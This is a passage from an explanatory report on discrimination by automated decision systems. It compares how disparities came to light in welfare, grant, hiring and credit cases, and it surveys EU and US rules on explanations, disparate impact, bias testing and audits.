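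Jobindex had tried to prevent bias by hiding names, photos and gender from recruiters, and in 2021 it stopped asking new job seekers for their gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may still have learned from choices that recruiters made when they could see names and photos. To measure the result, the researchers had to infer many people's gender from their first names.

### How the discrimination came to light

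Explanations of individual decisions did not expose the disparity in any of these cases.

| System | Could people read the model? | How the disparity came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam welfare | Yes | Outcome tables by group, from the city and then from journalists |
| Rotterdam welfare | No | Journalists' investigation of the system |
| Dutch student grants | Yes | Statistics on students' origins |
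| US health care | Not by reading its cost predictions alone | Comparison of patients' health at equal scores |
| Austrian employment service | A simplified version | Published weights, then outcome tables |
| Danish job portal | No | Outcome tables by gender |

Reading the model revealed discrimination only in the Austrian case, where gender was an explicit input. In the student grant case, the discrimination worked through proxies and went undetected for a decade, even though the model was much simpler.

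These cases are not a representative sample. A company that uses an attribution method to find a bias and fixes it before launch has little reason to report it publicly, so the table could understate how much explanations help during development. The table is still useful evidence about what exposes discrimination after a system is in use.

Access to the model matters more for explaining a disparity than for finding one. Barcelona's city employment agency used a commercial platform to find candidates, and neither the agency nor its auditors could see how the platform matched people to jobs. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, still found disparities in about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies. Men and women had almost equal outcomes overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the men's rate.

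The tables could not show whether the platform, the agency's staff or differences in qualifications caused this. The platform kept no record of the candidates it had left out, the staff did not document their reasons, and the data did not include qualifications or work experience. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, the firm whose audit method the study used, but the missing records would have limited any auditor.

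Outcome tables require knowing which group each person belongs to. Gender was missing from 24% of the Barcelona records. In the student grant case, the national statistics office supplied totals by country of origin, and Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could find differences in treatment without them. Their method repeatedly splits people into clusters to find one that the algorithm treats differently from everyone else. The cluster with the highest rate of "high risk" labels contained more students who were in vocational education and lived near their parents.

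This matched the group that the earlier audit had found to be disadvantaged. But education and distance from parents were two of the three features in the rule, so a cluster of students with high scores was bound to reflect them. The method showed which students the agency was targeting, but the researchers still needed the statistics on origin to see that many of those students had a non-European background.

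## What the law requires and what organisations do in response

Tables of outcomes by group revealed most of the disparities described in the previous section, but a rejected applicant seldom has a right to see such a table. In the EU and the US, applicants more often have a right to the reasons for their own rejection. Separate rules forbid discrimination, and a bank can obey the rules on giving reasons while breaking those on discrimination, or the reverse.

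*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) named discrimination law and data protection law as the main legal tools against discriminatory AI. The two could support each other, since people who don't know why a system refused them can't easily tell whether it discriminated against them. How much an explanation helps depends on the type of discrimination. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and an accurate list of a model's inputs can expose it. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, and detecting it requires comparing how the rule affects different groups.

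### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The regulation mentions an "explanation" only in its preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts how scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR created a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

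The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

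The Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but this is a counterfactual explanation and has the weaknesses described earlier.

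The Court also limited companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. A company that claims this protection must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The ruling could help someone detect direct discrimination. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex, and the value it had assigned to each. This would have shown whether being a woman had lowered her score, but not how women's scores compared with men's overall or whether low-scoring districts were home mainly to one ethnic group. The expert also proposed a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. The Court did not order this, though it accepted that a court or regulator may have to examine other people's data.

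According to the Court, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Getting an explanation can take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had told her enough. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still clarifying what she should receive, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Austrian court still had to decide the case.

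Many decisions also fall outside the right. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the right covers decisions that rest largely, but not solely, on automated processing. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. An employer whose staff weigh a model's recommendation for themselves may still not have to explain the recommendation, even though human reviewers often follow biased advice. The right could also change, because in July 2026 EU legislators were still considering a proposal to amend the GDPR (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

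### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on an AI system's output, whether the decision is automated or made by a person. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). That person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right exists only for "high-risk" uses listed in an annex to the Act. It covers most of these, including hiring and credit scoring, unless another EU law already provides the same right.

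Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but its status in December 2026 is uncertain. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed until 2 December 2027 both the rules that classify these uses as high-risk and the requirements for such systems. If a private company's system is already in use by then, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. A rejected applicant could invoke Article 86 today, but the bank could reply that its model does not yet count as high-risk.

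The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, may give borrowers a broader right to an explanation. They can request one whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person makes the final decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* predicts that lawyers will use the GDPR to interpret the directive, because the wording is similar. If they do, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* will affect what lenders have to tell these borrowers.

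### What a true reason leaves out

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. But the official commentary lets a lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against her. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that her residence was too short.

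Suppose a lender refuses everyone with less than five years of credit history and approves everyone else. It has 500 applicants from each of two groups. The table shows two possible situations.

| | Refused in group A | Refused in group B | Reason on every notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) | Length of credit history |
| Second situation | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) | Length of credit history |

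In both situations the lender sends 300 identical notices, and every one is true. A refused applicant cannot tell from her notice whether the rule affects both groups equally or refuses one group twice as often. A more detailed explanation would not help, because it would cover only her own application.

In the second situation, the lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact. A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, which also depends on the lender's justification. An investigator would need repayment records to check whether a short credit history predicts default in each group.

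She would also ask whether another rule could meet the lender's needs with a smaller gap. Suppose records of rent payments identify 40 of the refused applicants in group A and 100 in group B who would repay as reliably as the people already approved. Approving them too would raise the approval rates to 88% and 80%, a ratio of 0.91. The original notices would still be accurate, but the lender would find it harder to argue that its original rule was necessary.

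Counting reason notices by group makes them much more informative. In the second situation, the count would show that credit history accounts for the entire gap. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes such counts possible for home loans by requiring many lenders to report their reasons for refusal along with applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Credit cards and car loans have no equivalent public record.

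### Who still has to look at effects

Regulation B also contained an "effects test" for disparate impact, first published in 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule removing the test, effective 21 July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the agency will no longer use statistical evidence of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

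The legal dispute is about whether Congress meant to ban discriminatory effects. The CFPB reads the Act's phrase "on the basis of" as not referring to an action's effects, according to KPMG (2026). The National Consumer Law Center replies that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. As Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes, most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, but the CFPB adopted it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it was unclear whether courts would accept the agency's reading.

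The CFPB's new rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) did not alter the Fair Housing Act or state laws on disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal discrimination statute in 1991, so an agency cannot remove it by regulation. Federal agencies can still stop pursuing such cases, and a 2025 executive order directed them to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance and enforcement. Job applicants can bring their own suits, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, where a court preliminarily approved a nationwide collective claim that screening software discriminated by age.

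The CFPB, which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against many lenders, left the duty to give reasons in place. The lender in the example must still tell each person that her credit history counted against her, but the CFPB will no longer check whether the lender's rule causes unjustified differences between groups.

European law prohibits indirect discrimination, and an employer that withholds information can weaken its defence against a discrimination claim. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But if an employer refuses to disclose anything, a court can take the refusal into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An employer that gives a plausible reason may avoid this inference without revealing how it treats groups.

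### The privacy cost of testing for fairness

To compare approval rates across groups, an organisation needs to know or estimate which group each person belongs to. US lenders generally may not ask about race or sex except for purposes such as mortgage reporting. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. European companies can therefore compare men and women more easily than they can compare ethnic groups.

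Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 replaced this paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. They may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must limit access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them when the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

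Companies can now lawfully collect the data they would need to discover discrimination, but the regulation states explicitly that this extended permission does not oblige anyone to test for bias. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that providers and deployers can decide whether to test. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must look for bias and address it.

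The safeguards are needed because a file that records applicants' ethnicity and health could leak, or someone could use it to discriminate. The EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that the permission continue to apply only where strictly necessary, with clear limits and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

But two of the safeguards make it harder to check a correction. Amsterdam's model appeared fair after the city corrected it, and then the bias reversed on live applications. A company that deleted its sensitive data after a similar correction would have to collect more to notice the reversal. The rule against sharing the data with other parties also makes independent audits harder. If read strictly, it would leave an outside auditor dependent on totals calculated by the company's own staff, as the journalists in Amsterdam were.

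An organisation can reduce the privacy cost by collecting data from a sample. If p and q are two groups' approval rates, the number of people it needs from each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between approval rates of 40% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, an organisation would need data on about 350 people from each group. If the rates were 40% and 38%, it would need about 9,300 from each. Detecting smaller gaps therefore requires far more people to disclose sensitive information. Asking for volunteers is less intrusive, but those who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. Guessing ethnicity from names avoids asking people, but it puts some of them in the wrong group and creates sensitive records about people who never agreed to it.

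### What New York's audit law produced

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to automated tools that replace or substantially assist a person's judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the tool is in use. The summary gives each group's selection rate as a fraction of the highest group's rate, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law does not require employers to explain individual rejections, or to change a tool that performs badly in the audit.

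*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted the notice to candidates. Employers have substantial discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law or may have nothing to audit. The percentages are therefore not compliance rates. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

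In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Even an employer that wants to act on a poor audit needs more than the published ratios. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool for finding the individual decisions behind a group disparity. The tool replaces a candidate's protected attributes and known proxies with the values of the advantaged group, then scores the candidate again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, it flags the decision for review and lists the features responsible. In a test on US income data, with high income standing in for a successful application, using the tool to choose 5% of decisions for review found 55% of the people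 the attributes had harmed, while choosing by group membership found 6%.

This is one way to combine explanation with a test for discrimination. However, Barach defined harm by the same rescoring that the tool uses to find it, so much of the tool's success follows from that definition. The tool also misses proxies that nobody has listed. Correcting the flagged decisions reduced the group disparity substantially but left it short of the legal benchmark, because features treated as merit, such as education and working hours, also differed between groups.

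### Whether disclosure leads to repair

Critics of transparency rules argue that organisations can disclose a problem instead of fixing it. A New York employer can publish poor audit results, change nothing and still comply with Local Law 144. Explanations of individual decisions can have the same weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Edwards and Veale's argument that an accurate attribution can still fail as an explanation if it does not help the person challenge the decision or get an error fixed. Critics also argue that transparency rules shift the work of finding discrimination onto people like CK, who spent years in litigation over a phone contract.

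Published principles can be even easier to satisfy than a disclosure rule. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas. Telling participants to consider the profession's code of ethics had no observed effect on their answers. The dilemmas were hypothetical and the code was not a company's AI policy, but the result is a reason to doubt that principles alone change decisions. Barach also cites Raghavan and colleagues, who studied fairness claims by companies that sell hiring software and found the supporting evidence limited and impossible to compare.

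Defenders of disclosure reply that people can't demand a fix for a problem they don't know about. Their best evidence comes from commercial systems that classify the gender of faces in photographs. In 2018 an independent audit, *Gender Shades*, showed that products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

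Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These products had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women, much higher than those of the three companies named in the first audit. This suggests that public exposure prompted the corrections. The evidence is not conclusive, because there were no earlier audit results for Amazon and Kairos to compare, and the named companies may have tuned their products to a test they knew about. Better accuracy also did not settle whether anyone should use such systems.

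The two audits may have had different results because outsiders chose the face-analysis companies, tested them all on the same photographs and named them. In New York, employers decide whether the law covers them, and candidates can't easily compare employers' audits. Disclosure seems more likely to lead to fixes when the organisation can't control what is disclosed and someone else can impose consequences if it does nothing, although two cases are not enough to establish this.

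The amended AI Act could give information to bodies with more power than a rejected applicant. Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law request documents created or maintained under the Act when they need them for their work. They make these requests through the authorities that supervise AI systems. An equality body could then examine a lender's results for different groups without waiting for an applicant to suspect discrimination. But the documentation requirements for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum reported in 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise certain systems.
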